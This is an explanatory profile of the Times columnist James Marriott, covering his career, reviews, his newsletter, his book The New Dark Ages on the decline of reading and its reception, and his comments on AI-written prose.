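# James Marriott: critic and columnist at The Times, and author of The New Dark Ages

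## Who is James Marriott, and how did he become a columnist at The Times?

James Marriott is a British journalist who writes a weekly column on society and ideas for The Times, the London daily, where he also reviews books and podcasts. He writes an email newsletter called Cultural Capital. In 2026 he published his first book, *The New Dark Ages*, which grew out of a newsletter essay on the decline of reading. He worked in the rare book trade before moving to newspapers.

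### Education and the rare book trade

Marriott grew up in Newcastle upon Tyne and read English literature at Oxford, according to his publisher's biography, Penguin's *James Marriott*. He attended Lincoln College. His interview with Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell's *‘We’re hurtling into a new era’* (2026), gives the fullest account of his time there and what followed. He arrived expecting something like *Brideshead Revisited*, Evelyn Waugh's novel of glamorous undergraduate friendship, and took a year and a half to start enjoying Oxford as it was. He left "full of the idea of being a poet" but soon gave that up because he didn't think he could make a living from it.

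Marriott's first job was at Bernard Quaritch, a London antiquarian bookseller, where the items around him included a first edition of Milton, a legal document signed by Napoleon and a children's book from 1807. Cliveden Literary Festival's *James Marriott* (2023) gives his specialism as seventeenth- and eighteenth-century literature, while the Swedish publisher Bokförlaget Stolpe's *James Marriott* gives it as seventeenth-century poetry.

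He described the firm in The Times of 21 November 2019, in an article that a booksellers' association excerpted on its website. The firm's offices, he wrote in *UK's Times deputy literary editor, James Marriott, confesses "Bibliomania"* (2019), occupied a salmon-pink townhouse in Mayfair, with heaps of old verse and radical pamphlets and locked cupboards of manuscript fragments. One of the firm's most important clients was Robert Pirie, an American lawyer. As a young man on military service in Germany, Pirie had driven 15 miles in an army Jeep to get a copy of John Donne's *Devotions*, and he later paid $150,000 for a single Donne letter. After Pirie died, his books went to auction, and the Quaritch staff drank champagne in the front room while watching a live stream of the sale, which raised almost $15 million.

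Marriott begins the article by asking why he grows sentimental about the shops where he bought his books but not about his phone or his DVDs. He turns to Thomas Frognall Dibdin, the collector who made "bibliomania" famous as a diagnosis, and to Dibdin's account of Richard Heber, who filled eight houses with books. Andrea Mazzocchi, a former colleague who keeps 20,000 volumes in a small London flat, tells him that books were the cheapest way of getting close to antiquity. Much of the article consists of a private oddity, an old book and a conversation with someone who knows more, and Marriott uses the same materials elsewhere.

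Marriott wanted to write for the books section of The Times. He reviewed for smaller outlets until the paper's literary editor noticed him and took him on. Cherwell does not name the editor or the outlets. Marriott attributed much of this to luck and said he could easily have ended up outside journalism.

### Posts at The Times

There is no record of when Marriott joined The Times, and his progress there has to be pieced together from the titles other people gave him. He worked as an assistant on the books desk, according to both Bokförlaget Stolpe and Penguin Random House's *James Marriott*. This was presumably his first post at the paper. By November 2019 he was deputy literary editor. In autumn 2020, a Spectator podcast billed him as deputy books editor, according to the magazine's *James Marriott* page. These last two titles look like different names for the same job. He is not called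 books editor, the head of the desk, in any biography or billing found.

By July 2023 he was a columnist and book reviewer, and the Cliveden festival referred to his job as deputy in the past tense. He had therefore left that job at some point in the preceding three years, though he may have begun writing columns while he still held it. By October 2023 he was also reviewing podcasts. *James Marriott on Literature and the Art of Review* (2023), an episode of The Sacred, a podcast from the think tank Theos, introduced him as a columnist and a critic of both books and podcasts.

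### Reviews, essays and an interview

The Spectator printed Marriott's *Forbidden love and the beautiful game* (2017) on 18 March 2017. It is a review, of fewer than 400 words, of a novel by Ross Raisin about a gay footballer. Marriott opens well away from the book, with the proposition that tolerance is good for society and bad for novelists. A story of forbidden love needs somebody to forbid it, and a modern Emma Bovary could simply get a divorce. Raisin's way round the difficulty is professional football. Britain had 5,000 full-time players, Marriott writes, none of them openly gay, although about 500 statistically must be. (That assumes one man in ten, and he gives no source for it.)

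He turns to the plot only after this. Tom, released by a Premiership youth programme, signs for a struggling small club and falls for its groundsman in a world where discovery would end both their careers. Marriott admires the documentary side of the book, though he jokes that he longed for goals and got sackings and relegation trouble. He complains that Tom seems as detached from his own story as a Camus character, and that the love scenes are short and joyless when the passion is supposed to be overwhelming. Returning to the point he opened with, he concludes that Raisin has found a setting where love is still dangerous but has failed to make the love convincing.

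Air Mail, an online weekly, has reprinted many of his later pieces for The Times, bringing them to American readers. Its *James Marriott* page lists thirteen items, which range beyond books. Their subjects include Agatha Christie, Prince Harry's memoir *Spare*, Amazon's prequel to *The Lord of the Rings*, the Duchess of Sussex's business podcast, and the dullness of the super-rich, who he finds have neither hobbies nor quirks.

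*Scaling "Mount Proust"*, reprinted in Air Mail in January 2024, is Marriott's account of reading the whole of Marcel Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*, which runs to some 3,200 pages in most English translations. He begins with Guinness World Records, which certifies it as the world's longest novel at 9,609,000 characters, including spaces. He concedes that a serious reader might find this a doubtful honour, on a level with being the world's fattest man, but admits that the number tempted him. He made reading Proust his New Year's resolution at the end of 2022, and jokes about sizing up his secondhand twelve-volume set with a mountaineer's squint. He then argues for the book's merits against its critics, including the novelist Cormac McCarthy.

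Marriott defended this sort of literary ambition more directly in *James Marriott. The value of being pretentious*, a podcast from The Common Reader. He and the critic Henry Oliver discussed Iris Murdoch, *Harry Potter*, why men should read novels, and whether the crisis of modernity is really modern. Marriott's remarks on pretentiousness reminded Oliver of the philosopher Agnes Callard, who has written on aspiration, the process by which people acquire values they do not yet fully hold. Reading Proust as a New Year's resolution is a fair example, since a reader may begin partly for the glory of having finished and acquire a taste for the work along the way.

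In contrast, a column that Air Mail ran as *I Am Important* argues that people overrate being exceptional, and that an ordinary life may be something to embrace. Its place in the list, between the pieces on *Spare* and on Proust, suggests that it dates from 2023.

The longest of these pieces is a profile of the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. The Times published it online on 4 October 2025, and Air Mail ran it a week later as *The Last Enlightenment Man* (2025). Pinker's book on common knowledge prompted the profile, and much of Marriott's *Steven Pinker* (2025) explains the term. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and everyone knows that everyone else knows it. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, each person in the crowd can see that the emperor is naked. When a boy shouts it out, they learn that everyone else knows it too, and so they laugh.

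Marriott's second example is a man who invites a woman up for coffee after a date. She understands the proposition, but it is less certain that he knows she understands, and this doubt lets both of them save face if she says no. Marriott then turns to social norms, which exist only as long as people know that others recognise them. Public punishment once gave people this knowledge, because onlookers could see one another watching. Pinker claims that social media has given a billion people the power to punish in public with few consequences for themselves, and Marriott offers this as a possible reason why the past decade of American life has seemed so stupid.

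The portrait is openly admiring. Marriott mentions that Pinker's detractors see him as a new Dr Pangloss, Voltaire's foolish optimist, but does not put their case to him. When Marriott asks about an anti-rational backlash, Pinker replies that irrationality has become more unevenly spread. He says sport and medicine rely more on evidence than they used to, while irrationality has taken hold at the top of American government. Pinker partly blames scientists who took political sides, citing the public health experts who approved of Black Lives Matter marches during the pandemic, but he considers the Trump administration's campaign against university funding the greater danger.

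Towards the end, Marriott brings up phones, a few weeks after his own essay on reading. Pinker tells him that average marks on the multiple-choice part of his final exam have fallen from 85 to 75 per cent since 2004. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one course at one university and Marriott does not ask whether the exam, the teaching or the intake changed over those 21 years. Pinker notes that every ageing professor thinks students are getting worse, and says only that smartphones are probably connected with the decline.

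### "Millennial intellectuals" and Sally Rooney

Marriott coined the phrase "millennial intellectuals", which centres on feeling, the quality he found missing in Raisin. He first used it for a group of young women writers: Jia Tolentino, Sally Rooney, Naoise Dolan, Megan Nolan and Hera Lindsay Bird. He explained it to Nicholas Harris in an interview for the online magazine Review 31. This report draws only on extracts from the interview in a hostile blog post, Torpedo the Ark's *Yours Sincerely* (2025), so an opponent chose them.

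Asked what united these writers, Marriott said they were "unafraid to talk about feelings". He contrasted them with the intellectuals of the 1990s, whose taste for irony had made sincerity impossible. When Harris pointed out that there had already been a movement called the New Sincerity, which the novelist David Foster Wallace did much to popularise in the 1990s, Marriott replied that it had not been sincere enough.

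His test case was *Normal People*, Rooney's 2018 novel. Middle-aged people often told him they found it embarrassing and overwrought. He granted that it might have technical faults but defended it as deeply moving. Its characters are clever, good-looking and above all nice. He argued that novelists of the late twentieth century had made a show of writing about bad people, in the manner of Bret Easton Ellis, until it became an affectation, so he thought it "almost revolutionary" for Rooney to write about good people simply because some people are good.

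The blogger's first objection is that generations are a marketing fiction with no evidence behind them. This is a better objection to the word "millennial" than to Marriott's observation, since five writers can share a manner whether or not their birth years explain it. The second objection, that Marriott has mistaken niceness for literary merit, is stronger. He confuses an author's sincerity with the goodness of her characters, but a novelist can write sincerely about a murderer. Marriott seems to have noticed the weakness, because he called his own view "probably a really stupid attitude to literature". That leaves him with the narrower claim that fashion had made one kind of character hard to write about and Rooney ignored the fashion.

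Marriott has often returned to Sally Rooney's work. In autumn 2020 he and the journalist Emily Hill discussed on the Spectator podcast whether *Normal People* was overrated, and Air Mail has reprinted his pieces on the television versions of that novel and of *Conversations with Friends*.

### Writing a column every week

Marriott told Cherwell that having to find something new to say each week is "partly a nightmare". A colleague once warned him that every opinion column is "either obvious or wrong", and he still fears being banal. Otherwise, the routine suits him. Like an Oxford humanities undergraduate, he reads, tries to have ideas and hands in a weekly essay. Marriott, who was due to film two TikToks the following week, said that columnists were household names twenty years ago but are now a small part of a crowded field.

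In the same interview, Marriott said that people who write about ideas can overestimate how committed anyone is to them. He called human beings "social apes" who care far more about status than truth, and who tend to adopt opinions because doing so will raise their standing or help them fit in. As an example, he said that many people came to hold progressive views because everyone around them did, without ever wrestling with the arguments.

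He brought no evidence for this, and it would be hard to get, because someone who copies her friends' opinions looks much the same from outside as someone whose friends have persuaded her. The idea is close to Pinker's account of norms, which depend heavily on what people think others believe. It also bears on Marriott's view of his own newspaper. He told Cherwell that liberal ideas do not come naturally to people, and that for a long time institutions such as the BBC and The Times imposed them from above. If he is right, the authority of those institutions did more for liberalism than the arguments in their opinion pages, an uncomfortable conclusion for a columnist. His interviewer also saw a paradox in how the more seriously a writer takes ideas, the harder it is to respect the way most people acquire them.

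In *James Marriott*, an interview with George Eaton (2026) for the online publication Arguably, Marriott said that a columnist has to be careful not to project his prejudices onto the world. He gave the example of his worry about reading, which began with what he called habitual pessimism and conversations with friends. Then he wrote a piece on the troubles of the humanities. People kept telling him how hard it was to get their children to read books, and a lecturer said that *Middlemarch* and *Ulysses*, which she had once assigned, were dropping off the syllabus because her students could no longer manage them. He told Eaton that this was when he thought there was really something to his worry.

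## How did a newsletter essay on the decline of reading become a book?

Marriott developed his argument about the decline of reading first in a podcast, then in a long essay for his newsletter, Cultural Capital, and finally in his book *The New Dark Ages*.

The newsletter is free and goes out weekly on Substack, a platform writers use to email readers directly. Marriott usually opens an issue with a line about that week's column in The Times. He then works through half a dozen articles, talks and podcasts by other people, quoting them at length and adding a few sentences of opinion. In a typical issue, *Declining fertility optimism, architecture is getting better, the politicisation of the humanities*, he said his column was about the crisis in universities and wondered whether mass higher education might prove a post-war blip. He moved on to falling birth rates, the Mellon Foundation's influence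 on the humanities and an architectural walk down Victoria Street in London, and finished with *Rasselas*, the Samuel Johnson novel he was reading.

It is unclear when Cultural Capital began. The only readership figure comes from Marriott himself, who thanks more than 40,000 readers in an undated issue that Reletter, a newsletter directory, reproduces.

### From podcast to book

On 30 January 2025, Marriott discussed the end of mass literacy with Alastair Benn and Paul Lay in *The dawn of the post-literate society* (2025), a podcast episode from the online magazine Engelsberg Ideas. He published the newsletter essay under the same title, *The dawn of the post-literate society* (2025), on 19 September. By then, a columnist in The Critic had questioned the word "post-literate".

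By October 2026, the essay had over 21,000 likes and 6,000 restacks (reposts within Substack), according to Rushton's *Reading James Marriott’s The New Dark Ages* (2026), though these counts don't show how many people finished it. In the following weeks, Marriott repeated his case on the BBC, on the American network NPR and in a long interview with the left-wing outlet Novara Media, according to Griffith Review's *Gutenberg babble*. He also presented *How Reading Made Us*, a BBC Radio 4 series on the history of literacy, which Penguin's biography of him mentions without a date.

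Bodley Head published *The New Dark Ages* in Britain on 3 September 2026. Doubleday published the American edition, whose subtitle refers to the "death" of reading instead of the British edition's "end". In the week the book went to press, Marriott joked in *Are conservatives more post-literate than liberals?* about breaking into the printing factory to add handwritten footnotes. The book is short, with 167 pages of text by Rushton's count. Penguin's *The New Dark Ages* page calls it an instant Sunday Times bestseller and lists it as a book of the year for the Times Literary Supplement, Blackwell's and Waterstones (in politics).

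### The essay's argument

Marriott begins in the mid-eighteenth century, when large numbers of ordinary Europeans started to read, a change historians call the reading revolution. Printing was about three centuries old by then, but reading was mostly confined to the elite until schooling spread and books became cheap. British publishers brought out 6,000 books in the first decade of the century and more than 56,000 new titles in the last. People who had once read two or three books over and over now read whatever they could find, and a German clergyman complained that they were worse addicts than smokers and drinkers. Following the media theorist Neil Postman, Marriott connects the growth of print with the rising prestige of reason and the rapid development of science.

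He thinks a counter-revolution is now under way. He cites figures showing a decline in reading in America and Britain, an OECD report on literacy, and lecturers whose students cannot get through a novel. He puts the turning point in the mid-2010s, when smartphones became common in developed countries. He argues that a phone can take up the whole day, while cinema and television took up only part of it. After the mid-2010s, scores fell in PISA, the international tests of fifteen-year-olds, and more American school-leavers reported trouble thinking and concentrating.

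Marriott calls the result a post-literate society. Most people in it can read, but few read at length, and screens have replaced print as the main medium. The term annoys some who accept the trend. The blogger ayjay (2025) pointed out that worldwide literacy is higher than ever, and bet that the average person reads and writes more words a day now than in 1975.

Marriott's case for long reading draws largely on Walter Ong's *Orality and Literacy*, which distinguishes the habits of mind that go with speech from those that go with writing. Someone who tries to build a long argument aloud loses track of it, but a writer can cross out, rearrange and test each step, and a reader can reread a passage until it makes sense. Marriott's example is Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*, a 900-page book that nobody could have composed aloud or followed by ear. He also adopts the classicist Eric Havelock's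 claim that Greek philosophy began once people could write ideas down and examine them.

Writing also removes many ways of persuading people without argument, such as the weeping or sad music someone can use on TikTok. As reading declines, Marriott sees people returning to a style of talk that visitors from literate countries often noticed in oral societies and found mystical, emotional and quarrelsome. He adds in a footnote that this does not make literate societies better or more intelligent, and that oral societies are capable of staggering feats of memory.

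He expects creativity to suffer, because inventors and artists draw on books. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein described how printed textbooks let bright students at Renaissance universities overtake their teachers. Marriott argues that students who cannot read will depend on their teachers again. He partly blames screens for simpler pop songs, endless film franchises and fewer disruptive inventions, though he acknowledges that many other factors contribute.

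Marriott worries more about democracy. Print exposed the finances and abuses of the French monarchy to people who had known it through parades and portraits, and encouraged them to ask where power came from. The historian Orlando Figes notes that literacy was approaching 50 per cent in England, France and Russia when each had its revolution. Marriott treats the Lincoln–Douglas debates of 1858, in which one man spoke for an hour and the other replied for an hour and a half, as a high point of print culture. (He calls them presidential candidates, but they were competing for a seat in the Senate.) Short videos reward emotion and unsupported assertion, which suits populists. He grants that print cannot create democracy by itself, but considers it "almost certainly a necessary pre-condition", and fears that the liberal order may not outlast print.

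### What the book adds

In the book, Marriott moves the start of the decline back to television. As Rushton reads it, television was the big change, and the smartphone sped up a decline that had already begun. Marriott also writes more about himself than in the essay, including how his father, an English teacher, raised him to regard literature as the central part of life, and how he got rid of his smartphone.

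The book also has more on politics. According to Magras (2026), in *Starred Review*, Marriott argues that Newt Gingrich and Donald Trump succeeded because they saw that politics had to become entertaining. When Marriott reread the text before publication, he was slightly annoyed to find it much harder on Republicans than on Democrats, since he had not meant it as a partisan attack. He calls the whole change the "Great Simplification", and Cummins, in *The New Dark Ages*, stresses that Marriott considers it permanent.

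Some of the additions qualify the essay's argument. Marriott says that well-read people are no more ethical than others, and that reading will be around for a while even in the worst case.

### Has reading declined?

The essay's best-known figure is a 40 per cent relative fall in American reading for pleasure over twenty years. The Week's *Book reviews* (2026) summarises a review in which the critic Daniel Akst cites a 2023 finding that 16 per cent of Americans read for pleasure on an average day. If Marriott's figure uses the same measure, the share twenty years earlier was about 27 per cent, so most Americans did not read for pleasure on an average day then either.

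Surveys about books are less consistent. Akst cites one from 2022 in which fewer than half of American adults had read a book in the past year. Allan (2026), in *Declining reading threatens democracy*, puts the share who had read none at only a quarter, presumably because the questions differed. In *The Death of Print and the End of Democracy?*, published in The Common Reader, Henry Oliver repeats Gallup's finding that Americans read an average of 15.3 books a year in 1990, 14.5 in 2001 and 14.6 in 2025. This need not contradict the 40 per cent, because a few voracious readers can keep the average up while other people stop reading.

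The evidence on children is more consistent. Allan reports that the share of American thirteen-year-olds who never or hardly ever read for pleasure rose from 8 per cent in 1984 to 29 per cent in 2020. In Britain, the share of children who enjoy reading in their free time fell by 36 per cent between 2005 and 2025. Those figures end before 2026, so they cannot show whether there was any recovery that year.

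Marriott accurately quotes the OECD's 2024 finding that adult literacy had declined or stagnated in most developed countries. But Anthony Gottlieb writes in *Zombie iPocalypse*, his review of the book for Literary Review, that skills improved in some countries, including England. Where skills fell, the least literate readers accounted for most of the drop, and in some places a growing number of foreign-born readers explained part of it. This pattern does not fit well with the essay's picture of students at elite universities losing the ability to read novels, though it fits better with the book's claim that knowledge is again becoming the preserve of a minority.

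The *Bleak House* study is the weakest of the three. In the essay, Marriott writes that English literature students at American universities were unable to understand the novel's first paragraph. But Gottlieb points out that the researchers found that 49 of 85 students at two Kansas colleges struggled with the opening in 2015. That is 58 per cent of a small group, and with no earlier group to compare it with, it cannot show a decline. It is also weak evidence about phones, because by Marriott's own dating these students grew up before smartphones were widespread. In the book he says only that many students struggled. The Spectator's *Will this century see the end of books?* (2026) exaggerates the finding further than the essay did, describing an entire cohort of literature academics who could make nothing of the page.

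### Are phones to blame?

Most of Marriott's case against the smartphone rests on timing. PISA scores and self-reported concentration both worsened from the mid-2010s. Chris Ferguson's review in Reason, *‘The New Dark Ages’ is long on alarm, short on scientific literacy* (2026), accuses Marriott of cherry-picking. According to The Week, Ferguson objects that Marriott reports a record low in American students' reading scores in 2024 without mentioning that the scores peaked in 2012, several years after smartphones arrived. But a peak in 2012 followed by a fall roughly fits Marriott's theory, since he dates the damage from mass adoption rather than the first iPhone.

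The comparisons between countries are harder for Marriott to explain. Oliver notes in The Common Reader that the share of people in Spain who read for pleasure has risen every year since 2017 and reached 66 per cent in 2025. Among Spaniards aged 14 to 24 it was 75.3 per cent. England held steady in reading and maths in the latest PISA results and improved in science, while Scotland and Wales declined. Teenagers in all these places have phones, so phones alone do not decide the outcome, though they could still do harm that good schools or a strong book trade offset.

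The best causal evidence in the book concerns television. Cable reached different parts of Norway at different times, partly because of the terrain, so researchers could compare places with and without it. Ten years of exposure lowered IQ scores by 1.8 points. This design is much stronger than matching dates, because viewers did not choose when cable arrived. Oliver thinks the effect is too small to threaten a democracy. The finding still supports Marriott's decision to start the story with television, as does Gottlieb's observation that most of the decline in reading coincided with television's rise.

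Doug Belshaw, a researcher on digital literacy, objects to this kind of explanation altogether. He wrote *Literate communities have always looked different to their critics* after hearing Marriott on the BBC podcast *Radical with Amol Rajan*, and in it he compares blaming screens for social decline to blaming cars for traffic deaths. Nearly 800 public libraries closed in England between 2010 and 2019, as did more than half of youth clubs. Children from homes without books had depended on such places. Belshaw wants Marriott to blame the people who closed the libraries rather than those who stopped visiting them.

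Marriott does not appear to have replied, but he partly answers in the essay itself, where he describes the spread of screens as a theft from ordinary people and blames the technology companies. Library closures in England cannot explain what happened in America, or why English pupils do better than Scottish and Welsh ones, but they may explain who in England stopped reading.

Belshaw also complains that Marriott treats reading books as the whole of literacy. He points out that Aboriginal Australians kept maps, laws and histories in song, and that young people who grew up online have skills that reading tests miss. Marriott agrees that oral cultures achieve remarkable things. They disagree about whether anything except reading at length can train people to follow a long argument, and neither offers a way to test this.

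### Does democracy depend on reading?

The essayist in Griffith Review accepts that print shaped modern reasoning but calls Marriott's history simple-minded determinism, in which literacy brings progress and its decline must bring regress. Print also helped to create nationalism and scientific racism. Marriott opens his essay by saying that the reading revolution beheaded no monarch, which seems inconsistent with his later account of how print undermined the French crown. The essayist also suggests that Marriott's argument is circular, because anyone who makes literacy the cornerstone of civilisation will see any fall in it as civilisational decline.

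Marriott again seems not to have replied directly, but he had anticipated some of this criticism in the essay. There he calls his account highly simplified, lists economics, climate and chance among the things it leaves out, and cites the aftermath of the French and Russian revolutions as proof that print does not guarantee peace. The charge of circularity goes too far, because whether democracies weaken as their citizens read less is an empirical question that no definition of civilisation can settle.

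Alastair Benn, who had hosted the podcast in January 2025, takes the historical objection further in Engelsberg Ideas' *What did reading ever do for us?*. Marriott's account of French history leaves out the Wars of Religion and stops in 1789, before the Terror. Benn argues that highly literate men planned the Terror, and that fascism and communism were also movements of ideas that can't be understood without a literate mentality. Marriott attributes the disasters of the literate age to causes such as economic collapse and military humiliation. Benn's examples don't challenge the claim that democracy needs print, but they do weaken Marriott's forecast. If mass literacy accompanied both parliaments and the Terror, we can't infer much from its decline about which politics will follow.

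John Livesey reverses Marriott's cause and effect in *Literacy Is Another Casualty of the Decline of Democracy* (Jacobin, 2026). He argues that mass literacy was a by-product of the twentieth century's struggles for mass democracy, and that people have lost interest in a culture that elites once again control. If he is right, reading and democracy would still be correlated, as Marriott describes, but persuading people to read more would do little for their politics.

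Oliver asks how much reading a democracy needs, and from how many people. The scholars whose letters helped drive the scientific revolution were a small elite. By the middle of the nineteenth century, according to a historian he quotes, what people read most was probably posters, tickets, handbills and the newspaper. Literacy in Lancashire fell between the 1750s and the 1830s, during the supposed reading craze, because the cotton mills did not need literate workers. England still became a liberal country. Marriott gives no threshold, so it is hard to know how large a fall in reading would be dangerous.

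He is also less certain than he was. In the book he writes that "we simply don't know" whether literacy and democracy can survive without each other. He also told Cherwell that newspapers once helped scattered groups to think of themselves as a nation, and that nobody knows whether modern democracy can work when people no longer read the same ones.

### How reviewers received the book

Many reviewers admired the book. Matthew d'Ancona (2026), in *What happens when the world stops reading books?*, called it "an outstanding debut" and liked its emphasis on citizenship rather than the usual praise of reading for pleasure. Magras found it lively, heartbreaking and exceptional, but wondered whether smartphones are more corrosive than nineteenth-century penny dreadfuls. In The Washington Post, George F. Will suggested that Marriott might not be pessimistic enough. West (2026), in *Doomscrolling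 ourselves to death*, was also sympathetic, but Oliver identifies him as an early reader of the book, so he was not a neutral judge.

Even hostile critics tended to praise the prose. Ferguson (2026) called it lovely but advised people not to buy the book, complaining that Marriott used clichés about young people and didn't discuss book bans. The Spectator's reviewer disliked the journalistic habit of labelling every name, as in "the novelist Victor Hugo", and kept wanting to say "Oh, come off it". Gottlieb noticed that Marriott ignores audiobooks. Sunil Iyengar, who worked on a report comparing audiobooks with print, told Oliver that counting them makes the recent American decline in reading much smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

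Oliver, who had interviewed Marriott and appeared with him at events, thought Marriott had almost talked himself out of his pessimism by the last chapter, where books become the start of "a new and radical way of looking at the world". Oliver wished the book had begun there.

The Spectator's most serious criticism is about class. The reviewer had good libraries and an ambitious curriculum at a state school fifty years ago, and believes that a bookish child today is much more likely to come from a private school and a professional family. He says Marriott does not quite address this, but Oliver quotes a passage from the book about it. Marriott writes that rich parents can pay to keep their children away from screens, while poorer parents with several jobs and no money for childcare cannot. His example is a California school, popular with technology executives, where pupils may not use any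 technology until the eighth grade.

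## What has he said about AI and the ideas of the technology world?

Marriott mostly writes about AI in passing, as a writer who fears for his trade. In June 2023 he joined Paul Lay and Alastair Benn on an Engelsberg Ideas podcast, *AI and the threat to the arts*, to discuss whether AI posed an existential threat to the arts. His own remarks become more specific from June 2025, when he shared a book review that ChatGPT had written.

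### The review of *The Rachel Papers*

The book was *The Rachel Papers*, Martin Amis's first novel. Marriott posted three paragraphs of the review on social media and commented that you could "submit writing of this standard to a magazine and get published". According to The Critic's *Are we really “post-literate” now?* (2025), he also complained that a post-literate age was coming in which the ability to write coherently would be superfluous. "Superfluous" is The Critic's paraphrase, and others quoted only his comment about magazines.

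Even that brought him some mockery. In *Admin is crashing out*, an issue of his newsletter, Max Read called the review overwritten, clichéd and in places nonsensical. But he thought Marriott would probably have been right thirty years earlier, when magazines needed a lot of what a friend of Read's calls "F.O.B. voice", after the front-of-book pages before the features. Overworked staff filled those pages with items of 150 to 500 words on new books, films and restaurants, in prose that was fluent and knowing without being clever or funny. Read argues that ChatGPT has learned this voice from magazine archives just as demand for it is vanishing. He counts fewer than half a dozen good general-interest magazines left in America, and thinks the Amis review was not good enough for any of them and too wordy for the bad ones.

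Read concedes a good deal to Marriott here. If a machine can now produce the kind of prose that writers once earned a living from, Marriott was right about the machine, and the argument is only about who would still pay for such writing. Read also has American magazines in mind, whereas Marriott works for a British newspaper that still runs book reviews.

A partial test came on 6 January 2026, when The New York Times published a review by the English novelist Alex Preston of Jean-Baptiste Andrea's *Watching Over Her*. Almost three months passed before anyone told the paper that Preston had used a chatbot. He said he had been rushing and his draft was too short, so he had asked an AI tool to expand and smooth it. The published version also repeated phrases and passages from a Guardian review almost word for word. An article in the online magazine UnHerd judged that the affair had "half-vindicated"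 Marriott. It called the Amis review a pastiche of an older, more ornate kind of criticism, and argued that the Preston affair showed how far summary had displaced style in reviewing. "Half-vindicated" seems about right, because the editors accepted machine-assisted prose but had commissioned it from a novelist who had written a draft himself.

The Critic's pseudonymous books columnist, the Secret Author, replied to Marriott, whose columns and "carefully cultivated Young Fogeydom" he admires. He argues that literary people have always feared the future, and recalls that when he was a student, publishing executives wondered glumly whether the book had one. Drawing on Philip Waller's history of literary life in Britain between 1870 and 1918, he says that reading was a mass leisure activity only briefly, between the school reforms of the 1870s and the arrival of radio and cinema. It then became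 a minority interest again, with its higher end open to barely a few thousand people. He thinks that if AI does what Marriott expects, people will still write novels, but for a small and even snootier readership. He would consider this a shame, because it would shut ordinary people out of something they might enjoy, and he wants better books to get better publicity.

The Secret Author's history doesn't answer Marriott on AI, because it is about who reads for pleasure, while the prediction he attributes to Marriott is about who needs to write. Many people who never read novels have had to write reports, letters and job applications, and a machine that does this for them changes their lives whatever happens to fiction. The history is a stronger objection to Marriott's larger argument about reading and democracy, because if mass reading was already ending when radio and cinema arrived, it peaked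 before most British adults had the vote.

Marriott also discussed AI with Ian Leslie, who writes the newsletter The Ruffian. Introducing a later episode of his podcast, Leslie, in *Jasmine Sun On How AI Will Change Writing and Work*, recalled that Marriott was "quite worried" by how good chatbots had become at writing, and wondered whether this meant doom for human writers, especially journalists. One listener commented on The Ruffian that Marriott's main reservation was the effect on his own profession, while Leslie looked for a deeper reason to keep writing in human hands. (Another, who said his attention span was too short for podcasts, had asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the transcript.)

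A listener's comment is weak evidence of what Marriott said. But his essay on reading contains a deeper reason, the claim that people can work out a complex argument only by writing it down. On this view, people who hand their writing to a machine lose some of their ability to think, even if the machine's version is just as good.

### Technology companies

Marriott mentions AI only once in the September 2025 essay, in brackets at the end of a list of things today's students grew up with, after short videos, computer games and addictive algorithms. He says much more about technology companies. He writes that they like to think they spread knowledge and curiosity, but that to survive they "must promote stupidity", because rage and partisanship keep people on their phones. He therefore thinks that technology oligarchs have as great a stake in public ignorance as any feudal autocrat. He also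 thinks they are better at maintaining it, because they flood the culture with distraction, whereas the old monarchies tried, often ineptly, to censor dangerous writing.

This argument about incentives is plausible for businesses that earn more from advertising the longer people scroll. Marriott goes further and says the companies are "actively working to destroy human enlightenment". He gives no evidence in the essay that they intend this, and his argument doesn't require it, since a company that wants only attention could do the same damage. The argument also doesn't transfer easily to AI, because a firm that sells chatbot subscriptions to offices doesn't obviously profit from keeping its customers angry.

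Near the end he warns that technology companies are wiping out "literacy and middle class jobs", and that a second feudal age may follow. He doesn't explain how the jobs will disappear, but he probably has AI in mind, given what he had posted three months earlier. Henry Oliver, in The Common Reader, calls this fear "techno feudalism".

On 8 December 2025, Marriott spoke at a public discussion at the UnHerd Club in London with the journalist Ed West and the philosopher Kathleen Stock. In the notice for UnHerd's *The slop-ification of literature* (2025), the organiser asked whether accessible AI and ubiquitous smartphones were taking the West into a post-literate age. ("Slop" is a common term for low-grade content, especially when AI produces it.) The blogger behind Torpedo the Ark, who attended, wrote that all three speakers blamed AI and phones, and that their advice was essentially to read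 more and scroll less. He doesn't record who said what, so it is unclear from his account how much Marriott himself blamed AI.

The blogger objected that the speakers treated people as passive victims of technology companies, when most people love their phones and want to spend more of their lives online. He also objected that they ignored the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who thought the danger of technology lay in a way of understanding the world, not in the machines. The first objection is a fair challenge to Marriott's description of the screen revolution as a theft, though people can love something and still find it hard to put down. The second leads the blogger to dismiss talk of taking phones out of classrooms or keeping under-sixteens off social media, because he thinks the real trouble is 2,500 years of Western metaphysics. Even if he is right, those measures might still help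 children finish books.

### The newsletter in 2026

In January 2026, in Cultural Capital's *The elite student disability epidemic*, Marriott passed on an argument from the AI sceptic Gary Marcus about what Marcus calls semantic leakage. If someone tells a language model that a man likes yellow and then asks what he does for a living, the model is more likely than chance to answer that he drives a school bus. The two are unrelated, but the words that cluster around "yellow" overlap with those that cluster around "school bus". Marriott took this as a reminder of the "too easily forgotten fact" that language models match statistical patterns and are "not real intelligence".

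AI systems have since solved research problems that demand long chains of logical reasoning, so the phrase no longer describes well what they can do. It was never much comfort to writers either, because an editor deciding whether to pay for a review cares about the prose, not whether real intelligence produced it.

By April 2026, Marriott was more impressed. He wrote in one issue that AI writing had "improved immensely in the last few months" and that, with the right prompts, it was often very hard to tell from human work. He was puzzled that people talked less than they used to about the threat to writers. His evidence was an anecdote from an Economist podcast, in which a journalist asked colleagues to tell his column from an AI's and they couldn't really do it.

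He also quoted a New York Times report on romance fiction. A new publisher, Future Fiction Press, had released 19 AI-generated novels, which readers had downloaded 20,000 times. One novelist, who used to write 10 to 12 books a year under five pen names, had produced more than 200 in a year with AI's help. Those books sold around 50,000 copies in total and earned her a six-figure sum. That is about 250 copies a book, so her income depended on producing many books, and a novelist working without AI could not live on such sales. The report doesn't show whether her readers would otherwise have bought other authors' books.

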